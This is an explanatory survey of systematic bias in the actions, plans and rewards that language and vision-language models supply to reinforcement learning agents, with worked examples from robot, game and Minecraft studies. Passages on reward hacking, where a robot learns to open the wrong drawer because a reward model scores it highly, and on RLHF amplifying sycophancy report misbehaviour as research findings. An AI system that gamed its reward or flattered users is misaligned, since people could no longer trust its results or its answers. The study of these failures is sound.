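# Bias in the plans and rewards that language models give to reinforcement learning agents, and how well it can be corrected

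## Where a pretrained model enters a reinforcement learning agent, and what bias means there

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. It normally starts with no knowledge of its task. Large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge bodies of text, start with a good deal of general knowledge, as do vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text. Researchers therefore use these pretrained models to guide agents by suggesting what to do or by supplying the rewards. But the models also make errors, and some of those errors are consistently in the same direction. An agent that learns from a model can pick up such an error as a habit or discover that the error lets it collect more reward.

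### A robot and a drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated task in which a robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It counts an attempt as a success if the drawer has come out at least 54 mm, a distance read directly from the simulator.

The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the position of each drawer. An *action* is a command to the arm. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. In the Princeton dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) describes the central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving it to work out how to behave.

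What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment the drawer passes 54 mm, 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.99. Opening the drawer on the 50th step gives a return of 0.99⁴⁹, about 0.61, and opening it on the 100th gives about 0.37, so the agent gets a higher return by opening it sooner. A reward that comes from the real state of the task, as this one does, is a *ground-truth reward*.

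The reward is also *sparse*, which makes it hard to learn from. An untrained arm waves about and may not touch the handle in a thousand attempts. Every attempt then returns 0, so the learning algorithm gets no information about which attempts were better. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares training under these conditions to a random walk through the possible settings of the network, and shows why intermediate rewards help. A random walk needs time proportional to the square of the distance it has to cover, so rewards that divide the distance into three equal parts reduce the total time to 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 of the original. The argument assumes that somebody knows where to place the intermediate rewards.

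Engineers used to write reward functions by hand. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, note that good reward functions for complex tasks usually take a lot of manual trial and error, and that most hand-made ones are sub-optimal or produce unintended behaviour. This makes it appealing to get the reward from a pretrained model, which has already learned from text and images roughly how people do things such as opening a drawer.

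### Five places for outside advice

Surveys classify the roles of a language model in reinforcement learning differently. Cao and colleagues distinguish four: processing information for the agent, designing rewards, making decisions, and generating simulated experience or explanations. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) uses three: agent, planner and reward. For studying bias, it helps to split the reward role further, because the damage a wrong reward does depends on how the model supplies it.

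The most direct use is to let the model choose actions. It receives a description of the scene and returns a command, or a short list of sensible commands for the policy to choose from. This saves much of the early trial and error, and Schoepp and colleagues point out that even occasional correct advice can shorten exploration. The agent then depends on the model's preferences among actions. If the model supplies the list, the agent never tries a good action that the list omits.

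At a higher level, the model acts as a *planner* and proposes sub-goals, such as reaching the middle handle, closing the gripper and pulling. The policy then only has to learn short skills, which is far easier than learning a whole long task. The model can produce the full plan in advance or one step at a time. Schoepp and colleagues judge the full plan more efficient but riskier in changing surroundings, while stepwise planning can react to feedback but takes more computation. Either way, the agent depends on the plan being right for this particular cabinet, and a plan that omits unlocking the drawer will fail however well the policy has learned to pull.

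A language model can also write the reward function as code. For the drawer, the code might reward the agent for bringing the gripper closer to the middle handle and again for every millimetre the drawer moves. This spares the engineer trial and error, and a person can read the result. But the agent depends on the formula at every step of training, and if the formula rewards closeness too much, the arm will learn to hover beside the handle.

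Where a reward already exists, the language model can add to it. The simulator still gives a reward of 1 for an open drawer, and the model adds small rewards for states that look promising, so the agent gets its first useful signal sooner. This works as long as the agent cannot get more total reward by collecting the small rewards than by opening the drawer.

The last use is to have a VLM judge, from video of an attempt, whether the robot did the job or how far it got. A real kitchen has no simulator to measure distances, so using a VLM avoids fitting sensors or paying a person to watch. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the attraction as reuse, since one evaluator that takes the task description as an input can serve many tasks without a new hand-made reward for each. The policy then depends on which differences the VLM can detect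 in the images.

An agent can often recover from bad advice about actions or sub-goals. If the reward still comes from the true state, following a bad suggestion brings no reward, and the agent can learn to ignore it, provided it is free to depart from the advice. The agent can't recover from a bad reward in this way, because it has no other standard by which to detect the error.

### Bias and noise

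*Noise* is error that averages out. *Bias* is a systematic error that leans the same way each time and so survives averaging.

Suppose a VLM estimates from a photograph how far the drawer is open. The true figure is 46 mm, short of the required 54. Each answer contains an overestimate of 10 mm that all the answers share, plus a scatter of about 20 mm that varies independently from one answer to the next. Now ask 100 times and take the average. The scatter shrinks by the square root of 100, from 20 mm to 2 mm. The shared error is still 10 mm. In general, if answer *i* has the error b + uᵢ, the average of N answers has the error

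b + (u₁ + … + u_N)/N,

and only the second term shrinks, in proportion to 1/√N.

In this example, averaging makes the system more likely to declare a false success. With normally distributed scatter, a single answer lands above 54 mm about 54% of the time, and the average of 100 answers does so about 84% of the time.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the shared error in real models. They asked 15 openly available models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated, repeating each question about 350 times per model. In the median model, the error common to all its answers to a question made up 91% of the variance. Averaging a team of 30 answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with 74–79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced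 the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so agreement among repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right.

Asking several different models helps less than one would hope. In the same experiments, mixtures of five models of similar accuracy did 6.6% better than teams drawn from a single one of them, but no mixture beat its most accurate member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models (3 to 72 billion parameters) on general-knowledge questions, so their percentages may not carry over to a judge of robot videos, although the arithmetic does.

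### False rewards and reward hacking

A *false positive reward* is reward for behaviour that did not do what the instruction asked. A *false negative* occurs when the agent did the task but did not get the reward. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example of each from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots. In the false positive, the video's final frame shows a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it, and the model gives the robot 5 out of 5. In the false negative, the robot pulls a drawer open and the model gives it 2 out of 5.

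False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. In an early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped a correct reward at a chosen rate. Learning suffered badly when failures were marked as successes, but much less when successes were marked as failures. Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for VLM rewards. They argue that a false positive makes the agent look closer to the goal than it is, when it must still go back and do the step properly.

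The number of failures also plays a part. A beginner fails most of the time, so the judge has many more failures than successes to misjudge. If 5 attempts in 100 succeed and the judge classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, it rewards 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures on average. About two thirds of the rewards then go to failures.

Huang and colleagues call both kinds of error noise, but the errors they trace to a recurring flaw in a similarity score would survive averaging and so count as bias. Random false positives slow training by making good and bad attempts harder to tell apart, but they don't favour any particular mistake. A biased judge rewards the same mistake too highly every time, so an agent trained to maximise reward learns to repeat it. This is *reward hacking*, which means learning behaviour that scores well on the given reward without doing the intended task.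 *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) warns that with VLM rewards even small errors can be enough to change the learned policy drastically.

In the drawer task, when the robot pulled out the upper drawer instead of the middle one, a reward model called Robometer scored the attempt as highly as a correct one. Luo and colleagues found that training on Robometer's scores made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. They call an attempt a *wrong-object failure* when the robot performs the requested action on an object other than the one named.

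How accurate a reward must be therefore depends on its use. Picking the best of several finished recordings requires only that the scores rank them correctly. Training a policy on the scores requires more accuracy, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy needed grows with the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the policy is trained to raise the reward.

### Where the bias comes from

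Much of this bias comes from skewed frequencies in the training data. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk" because text so often pairs short distances with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In their mathematical account, when the prompt does not shift the balance between two competing associations, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how often each association occurred in training. On 500 everyday choices with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4% across four model families.

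The same thing happens with images. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, showed 16 vision-language models ordinary pictures and altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked for a count. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. Of the wrong answers, 77% gave the usual number for that animal or object, whereas bad counting alone would have produced scattered errors.

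Raw frequency is only part of the explanation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a uniformly random number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of its answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that models' choices are closer to uniform before instruction tuning, the training that teaches them to follow requests. Instruction tuning adds some preferences and strengthens others.

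Training to please human raters happens in this later stage. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, fit a reward to those preferences, and train the model to score well on it. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the fitted reward will score such answers higher, and further optimisation amplifies the tendency. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user.

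Some of this plausibly carries over to judging robots, where VLMs tend to call failed attempts successful. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their counting test because VLMs tend to answer "yes". It is not settled how much of that tendency comes from the raters.

The remaining source of bias is lack of contact with the environment at hand. A language model has read about drawers, but it does not know that a particular drawer sticks or opens only when the one above it is shut. Schoepp and colleagues observe that a robot may be unable to carry out a language model's plans for this reason. The model lacks the same fact on every query, so the error repeats. The usual response is *grounding*, which ties the model's output to the actual environment through observations, outcomes or estimates of what the agent can do. Schoepp and colleagues caution that the outside knowledge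 used for grounding may have its own biases.

### The position in early 2025

In 2024, Cao and colleagues listed systematic biases among the field's challenges and warned that a language model making decisions for an agent may inherit the biases of its training data. A February 2025 survey by Schoepp and colleagues listed inherent bias as one of four open problems, alongside grounding, the representation of numerical data, and action advice. They traced the bias to data, training procedures and model architecture, and gave the example of a language model that could state the right strategy for Rock-Paper-Scissors but still favoured Rock.

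They wrote that "few works target de-biasing" and thought existing techniques only partly dealt with the problem. They saw promise in correcting a model's output through feedback from the environment or learned estimates of an action's value, but this work was still mostly limited to high-level planning. They hoped the reinforcement learning agent's own exploration might expose the biases systematically.

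Research has advanced since then, especially on rewards. By November 2026, Liang and colleagues had organised 114 methods for judging robot behaviour and run 27 evaluators through the same tests on real robot videos. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select among them. Scores given during an attempt still tracked how far along the execution was more closely than the actual state of the task, and none of the evaluators signalled when the camera view needed to make the judgement was missing.

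## Letting the model choose actions: skewed choices, and a learned policy as the remedy

Rock-Paper-Scissors is a simple test of whether a language model can act on a strategy it states correctly. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the game. The prompt told the model to reason about the Nash equilibrium, meaning the strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and then to choose a move. In all 100 games, GPT-4 correctly answered that a player should pick each move at random with probability 1/3, but its choices clearly favoured Rock.

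How much this skew hurts the model depends on the opponent. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose the model plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities (r, p, s). An opponent who always plays Paper beats Rock and loses to Scissors, so it averages r − s per game. With made-up probabilities of (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the opponent would average 0.45 per game, or 45 more wins than losses in 100 games. With a milder skew of (0.40, 0.33, 0.27), it would still average 0.13.

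Always playing Rock earns s − p, and always playing Scissors earns p − r. The three amounts add to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive. An opponent who knows the probabilities can therefore profit from any departure from 1/3 each. The bias shows up only over many games, because Rock is a good move in any single game.

Equal odds aren't always right, either. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) includes a version of the game with unequal payoffs, where the equilibrium is to play Paper half the time and Rock and Scissors a quarter each.

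### Newer models have the same problem

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) removed the game and asked models to answer 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. When the stated probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 in only 2 of 100 independent attempts. All eight models tested almost always gave whichever answer had a probability above 50%. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it to the maximum for Gemini 2.5 Pro had essentially no effect.

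When the odds were exactly 50%, the choice depended on preferences for particular words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, favoured "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien". But when Yang and Zhang lowered the probability of a favoured word to 49%, the model stopped choosing it. So models tend to choose a favourite word when the odds are equal, as in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, and pick the likeliest action every time when the odds are unequal. Always picking the likeliest action is probably worse for a reinforcement learning agent, which has to try unpromising actions now and then to find out whether they are better than they look. A designer who asks a model to try an alternative one time in ten can expect that it will almost never do so.

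*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that stronger models randomise more when the prompt states that equal odds are the equilibrium, but weaker models play deterministically whatever the prompt.

In November 2026, Foster (*Do Language Models Mix?*, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5) on a lopsided form of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Column gets 1 unit of money for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 2 units for the other two combinations. Row gets a large prize for Top-Left, whose size Foster varied.

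If Row plays Top with probability t, Column's expected payoff is t + 2(1 − t) from Left and 2t + (1 − t) from Right. These are equal only when t = 1/2. At any other value, one choice is better for Column, and Row would want to avoid it. Row should therefore play Top half the time, however large Row's own prize is. With reasoning switched on and the prize at 8 units, all six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers. In an earlier experiment, people chose Top 96% of the time.

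The models' reasoning was often correct up to the last step. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies in the sample Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one, it wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one".

Showing the models their own earlier choices produced a different bias. When told to choose between two letters with equal odds, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Fair coin flips would do that in about 12 of the 48. Five of the six models got close to the right overall share by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time, a pattern an opponent could easily predict.

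A random-number tool worked much better. When the models had to follow stated probabilities, the tool cut every model's average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, though, the models could decide whether to use it. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize was large, so its play hardly changed. An informed opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool most of the time.

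It is safer, then, to have ordinary code make every random draw. But the designer still needs the right probabilities, and in most tasks nobody knows them in advance.

### A trained policy that chooses among the model's suggestions

Xu and colleagues' solution was to learn the probabilities by reinforcement learning. They worked with Werewolf, a party game in which players talk, lie and vote. Two of the seven players are Werewolves, who know each other's roles. The other five, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers, know only their own roles. Each night the Werewolves pick a victim, the Seer checks whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors speak in turn and vote somebody out. The village side wins if it eliminates both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

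Before each decision, the agent's language model sorts the record of the game into facts, probable truths and probable lies. For every other player, it also lists a likely role, a reliability score from 1 to 10, and the supporting items from the record. Statements from players who score above 6 count as probable truths.

The language model then proposes three actions that follow different strategies. It lists all three at once for a vote or a night action, but writes candidate speeches one at a time, with each new prompt containing the earlier suggestions and an instruction to write something strategically different.

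A small neural network chooses among the suggestions. Another model first converts the description of the situation and each suggestion into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The network compares these lists and gives each suggestion a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. Since the network can score any text, it doesn't need a fixed list of actions.

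This network is the policy. Its main reward is +100 for winning and −100 for losing, with small additions for events such as voting for a Werewolf. Because this is a ground-truth reward, the policy can learn not to choose the language model's poor suggestions.

In each training game, four players use the current policy. The other three are drawn from a population of earlier versions of the policy and language-model agents instructed to play in a particular style, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser. This is meant to prevent the policy from learning habits that work only against copies of itself. The version trained with the population won 30% of games on the village side and 70% as the Werewolves, compared with 26% and 66% for a version trained only by playing itself.

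Training changed the agent's choices in different directions depending on the situation. On the first night, the Werewolves know nothing about the other players and should choose a victim at random. The language model on its own favoured Player 0, so a Doctor could save the victim by always protecting Player 0. The trained policy spread its choices almost evenly. The Doctor should protect itself on the first night, because anybody else might be a Werewolf. The language model protected somebody else with probability 0.38, while the trained policy protected itself with probability 0.94. When two players claimed to be the Seer, the language model playing a Villager declined to vote with probability 0.69, although one of them had to be a Werewolf. The trained policy abstained much less often.

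The trained agent had the highest win rates on both the village and Werewolf sides in a tournament against four other designs. Xu and colleagues also had single agents join games with six people. The trained agent won 36% of its games on the village side and 67% as a Werewolf, compared with 29% and 54% for the language model without the policy. Human players in the same position won 38% and 66%. Each figure comes from about 100 games, so chance could shift it by around 5 percentage points, and the gap between the two agents on the village side could be due to chance. The evidence for an improvement is that the trained agent did better in both roles and against several kinds of opponent.

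To find out which parts mattered, Xu and colleagues removed them one after another and had each reduced agent play against the full one.

| Version of the agent | Win rate, village side | Win rate, Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Language model chooses among the three suggestions | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Language model proposes a single action | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Single action, without working out the roles first | 0.16 | 0.54 |

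The language model won about as often when it chose among three varied suggestions as when it made only one, because its bias had moved from proposing an action to selecting one. The varied suggestions helped only when the trained policy chose among them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training, since a random draw among the three would also have removed the language model's bias in selecting.

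The policy also worked with language models that were not used to train it. Xu and colleagues trained it on suggestions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet it raised GPT-4's win rate from 0.23 to 0.35 and that of the much smaller LLaMA-7B from 0.14 to 0.19. A team could therefore replace the language model without immediately retraining the policy. A large change in the rules, such as new conditions for winning, would require retraining.

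### Extending the remedy to open-ended speech

The policy is still limited to the three suggestions, which matters most for speeches, where a player could say almost anything. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, therefore also trained the language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (a small open model from 2024), using a method they call Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO).

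LSPO starts by having the model play against itself and collecting its speeches. A clustering algorithm groups speeches with similar meanings. One group might contain false claims to be the Seer. Werewolf then becomes a game with a limited number of moves, in which a player chooses a kind of speech instead of exact words.

A method from poker programs, counterfactual regret minimisation, then solves this simpler game. The program plays repeatedly and keeps a running total, called the regret, for every kind of speech a:

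R_t(a) = R_{t−1}(a) + u(a) − u(σ_t)

Here u(a) is the payoff from giving that kind of speech in round t, and u(σ_t) is the payoff from the current strategy. Positive regret means the player would have done better by giving that kind of speech more often, so the strategy shifts towards it.

Finally, LSPO takes the alternative speeches that the model wrote for the same situation, ranks them by this result, and trains the model to make the better ones more likely. The retrained model produces new kinds of speech, and the process starts again. (The paper describes the speech with lower regret as the better one, which is the reverse of what the formula implies. Anyone rebuilding the method should check the sign.)

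At first, players in one group of Werewolf speeches gave away that they were Werewolves. That group disappeared with training, and groups for made-up Seer reports and for defending a fellow Werewolf replaced it. Against the final version of the agent, the win rate as Werewolves rose from 0.54 after one round of training to 0.73 after three, and the village side's rate rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

LSPO's advantage over the earlier agent is much less certain. Against the same opponent, the earlier agent had win rates of 0.69 as the Werewolves and 0.25 on the village side. The differences are far smaller than the reported error ranges, which are mostly around ±0.1. LSPO is a way to widen the range of suggestions, but these results don't show that it wins more games than a policy choosing among suggestions from an untrained model.

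### Judging a reward by what it was next to

A model can also favour an action because of how its past rewards compared with those of the options offered alongside it. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested this with a bandit task, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it has to learn. The options were eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After 20 rounds, the model had to choose between machines from different pairs, with the full record of payoffs still in the prompt.

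A choice between the $18 and the $21 machine shows the bias. The $21 machine pays more, but it had been the worse machine in its pair, while the $18 machine had been the better one in its own. GPT-4 Turbo, the same version that Xu and colleagues used for Rock-Paper-Scissors, chose the $21 machine in only 17% of runs. In the two other choices of this kind with a $3 difference, it chose correctly in 13% of runs. Llama-2-70B chose correctly in close to 50% of runs on all three.

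Telling the models to state how many dollars they expected from each machine before choosing nearly removed the bias. GPT-4 Turbo's correct choices rose to 97%, 100% and 80%, and Llama-2-70B's to 80%, 80% and 93%. Asking the models to rate their feelings about each machine had little effect. Adding remarks to the record such as "4 dollars more than" the other machine made the bias worse, and GPT-4 Turbo's correct choices fell to 3%.

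*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) tested four models from 2023 and early 2024 on five bandit tasks. Explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on new combinations from 77% to 73%. A designer who tested the agent only on the original pairs would therefore miss the harm. Gemma-7b, which had received no instruction tuning, also showed the bias, so at least some of it can arise from ordinary training on text.

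Hayes and colleagues describe the models' behaviour with a simple formula for the value that a reward contributes to learning:

v = (1 − ω) × (absolute value) + ω × (relative value)

The absolute value rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 using all the rewards so far. The relative value does the same using only the rewards in that round, so in a pair the better reward gets 1 and the worse gets 0. The weight ω determines how much the relative value counts.

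Even a small ω can reverse a choice. The average payoffs run from $15 to $36, so the $18 machine has an absolute value of 3/21 and the $21 machine 6/21. Their relative values are 1 and 0. The $18 machine therefore scores higher when (1 − ω) × 3/21 + ω > (1 − ω) × 6/21, which simplifies to ω > 1/8. Hayes and colleagues estimated ω at 0.13 on average with neutral prompts and 0.26 with explicit comparisons.

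Estimating first works here because the better action is the one with the higher estimate. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, no estimate determines which move the model should make in a particular game, and GPT-4's correct reasoning did not help.

### Settling too early on a good option

A greedy model, which always picks the option with the highest reward so far, may never find a better one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how much Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024, explores. With ten options and 50 turns, the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65% of the options on average, and the 2-billion version only 40%. They mostly stopped trying new options after about ten turns. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even when the reward was low. The largest mostly did not do this,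 but it was still greedy.

Better calculation did not solve this. Schmied and colleagues had the 27-billion model apply the upper confidence bound rule, which gives each option a score made up of its average reward plus a bonus for having been tried rarely. The model identified the highest-scoring option correctly 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it went on to choose the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time, and the option that the rule required only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choices.)

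Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning and actions that led to higher payoffs. The share of options that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12%. It also became less likely to repeat frequent actions, though it still tended to repeat those that had appeared many times. Adding a reward of 1 for trying each new action raised the share of options tried from 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, training raised the 2-billion-parameter model's average result from 0.15 to 0.75.

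The largest improvement in the bandit tasks came from a much simpler fix, in which the program made the model try every option once at the start. With this change, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model came close to the performance of the upper confidence bound rule. The model could choose well once it had the information, but it did not gather it on its own. For a small set of actions, forcing early exploration in code is therefore worth trying before any training. It is impractical with thousands of possible actions or when trying one could break the robot.

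### Social bias

Models' actions can also reveal social biases that direct questions miss. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had GPT-4o describe imaginary people of a given gender, ethnicity or political outlook, then act as them in situations such as deciding whether to evacuate before a flood. Choices differed significantly between groups in 11 of 12 tests, but when they asked the model directly which group was more likely to make a choice, its answers were significantly biased in only 1 of 12. When the authorities advised against joining a protest, 99 of 100 characters described as Asian stayed away, while every character described as Black or Native American joined. Where earlier research on real people allowed a comparison, the model's differences between groups were in the same direction but often far more extreme. Li and colleagues did not train a reinforcement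 learning agent, so their results don't show whether an agent that learned from such choices would adopt the bias.

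## Asking the model for a plan: false beliefs about the world, and correction from experience

A mistake in a plan can do more damage than one badly chosen action, because every later step depends on it. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from the middle drawer of a cabinet, and each drawer locks while any other is open. A language model might generate a plan that the robot can't carry out, such as unlocking the drawer with a key it doesn't have. Or the plan might be to pull the middle drawer while the top one is open. The robot can reach the handle, grip it and pull, but the drawer stays shut because the plan rests on a false belief about how the cabinet works.

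These errors need different corrections. An estimate of what the robot can do is enough to reject the plan involving the key. To fix the other plan, the planner has to learn that the top drawer must be shut. If nobody supplies that fact, the planner can learn it only from what happens when the robot tries.

### Plans the agent cannot carry out

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with impossible steps in a system called SayCan. They gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". At each step, a language model estimates how likely each skill is to be the right next step for the instruction. A second network estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete that skill from where it is now. SayCan multiplies the two estimates:

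score = P(skill is useful | instruction, steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

The robot performs the highest-scoring skill, SayCan adds it to the list of steps so far, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest.

The estimate of success comes from reinforcement learning. A *value function* predicts the return an agent can expect from a given state. If the reward is 1 for completing the skill and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success.

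Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and the robot can't yet see a sponge. With made-up estimates, three skills might score as follows.

| Skill | Useful | Succeeds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge above finding one, but the robot goes to find one first. An example on the website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* has the same result. Once the sponge is in view, the estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.85. The score for that action would then be 0.51, and the robot would pick up the sponge.

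The multiplication also determines how much bias SayCan can correct. The language model rates picking up the sponge twice as useful as finding one, so SayCan chooses to find one only if that is estimated to be more than twice as likely to succeed. If every skill is equally likely to succeed, SayCan chooses the one the language model rates highest. A robot asked for a snack other than an apple may well be able to pick up the apple, so the estimates of success would not rule that out, and SayCan did struggle with requests of this kind.

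On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out successfully 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the language model planned correctly in the mock kitchen 67% of the time, so the estimates roughly halved the planning failures. They helped most on the 11 instructions whose correct plan depended on the robot's current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. The estimates raised the rate of correct plans on these from 18% to 64%. They made no difference when the instruction spelled out the steps (93% either way).

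SayCan depends on the value estimates being right. If the network wrongly gave the robot a 60% chance of picking up the absent sponge, that skill would score 0.36 and be chosen. Ahn and colleagues attributed 35% of the errors to these estimates and 65% to the language model, which often stopped too soon, for example after bringing one of two objects. The fixed list prevents absurd suggestions, but it also limits the robot to the skills on it. And if a skill fails despite a high estimate, SayCan can't easily react.

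### Telling the planner what happened

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) lets the language model react to the result of each skill by adding a short report of it to the prompt. The report may come from a detector that decides whether the skill succeeded, a program that lists the visible objects, or a person. The model then uses the instruction, the steps so far and the reports to propose the next step. In one trial, the robot failed to lift a purple block. After a person told the model that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

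A comparison with SayCan used the same kitchen robot for 120 trials. In some trials, people interfered so that the robot's skills failed. In those trials, the robot with SayCan completed 12.5% of the simple manipulation tasks and none of the tasks that involved drawers or moving around the kitchen. With reports on success and on the objects present, it completed 33% of the simple manipulation tasks, 44% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the tasks that involved moving around. Over all 120 trials, the completion rate was 31% with SayCan and 60% with the reports.

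A person supplied the lists of objects in the kitchen, so these results show what accurate reports can achieve. In a separate tabletop experiment that used an automatic object recogniser, the robot completed 90% of its tasks with continuing reports and 20% when it looked at the scene only at the start. Each figure comes from just 20 runs.

Errors in the reports lead to errors in the plan. If the detector misses a success, the robot wastes time trying again, and if it reports a success that didn't happen, the planner continues as if the step had been completed. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that the language model sometimes ignored even accurate reports and proposed skills involving objects that were not there. The reports also affect only the current prompt. If the robot's attempts show that the middle drawer opens only when the top one is shut, the system doesn't store that rule for the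 next task.

### Storing beliefs outside the language model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, built an agent called XENON that stores what it has learned and corrects it by counting successes and failures. In Minecraft, players gather materials to make tools, which they need to gather better materials. Every item has exact requirements, so it is easy to check whether a planner has them right.

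XENON's planner is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from early 2025. When Lee and colleagues checked its initial guesses for 75 items, it named the right requirements for 23% of them and also got the quantities right for only 8%. Another 8% of the items did not exist in the game, and 23% depended on items that did not exist.

XENON stores these guesses in a *dependency graph*, a network with an arrow from each item to every item that requires it, labelled with the quantity required. To plan, it works backwards from the goal. For example, an iron pickaxe needs iron ingots, which need iron ore, which needs a stone pickaxe, and so on down to items with no requirements. For each item on this list, the agent chooses one of three actions: mine, craft or smelt. A separate program, the controller, then moves the character and reports only whether it obtained the item.

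When the agent obtains an item for the first time, XENON replaces the guess in the graph with what the agent actually used. Failures are harder to interpret, because the agent may have chosen the wrong action or lacked something it needed. XENON therefore counts the successes S and failures F of each action for each item, and rules an action out when

F ≥ S + 2.

The language model can then choose only from the remaining actions. If an action has already worked for an item and XENON hasn't ruled it out, the agent reuses it without asking the language model.

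Once XENON has ruled out all three actions for an item, it treats the requirements in the graph as wrong. It discards them, guesses new ones and resets the counts, so that every action can be tried again.

For example, the language model guessed that an iron nugget needs iron ore and a crafting table, but it actually needs an iron ingot. An agent with ore but no ingot will fail twice each at mining, crafting and smelting. After these six failures, XENON treats the guessed requirements as wrong.

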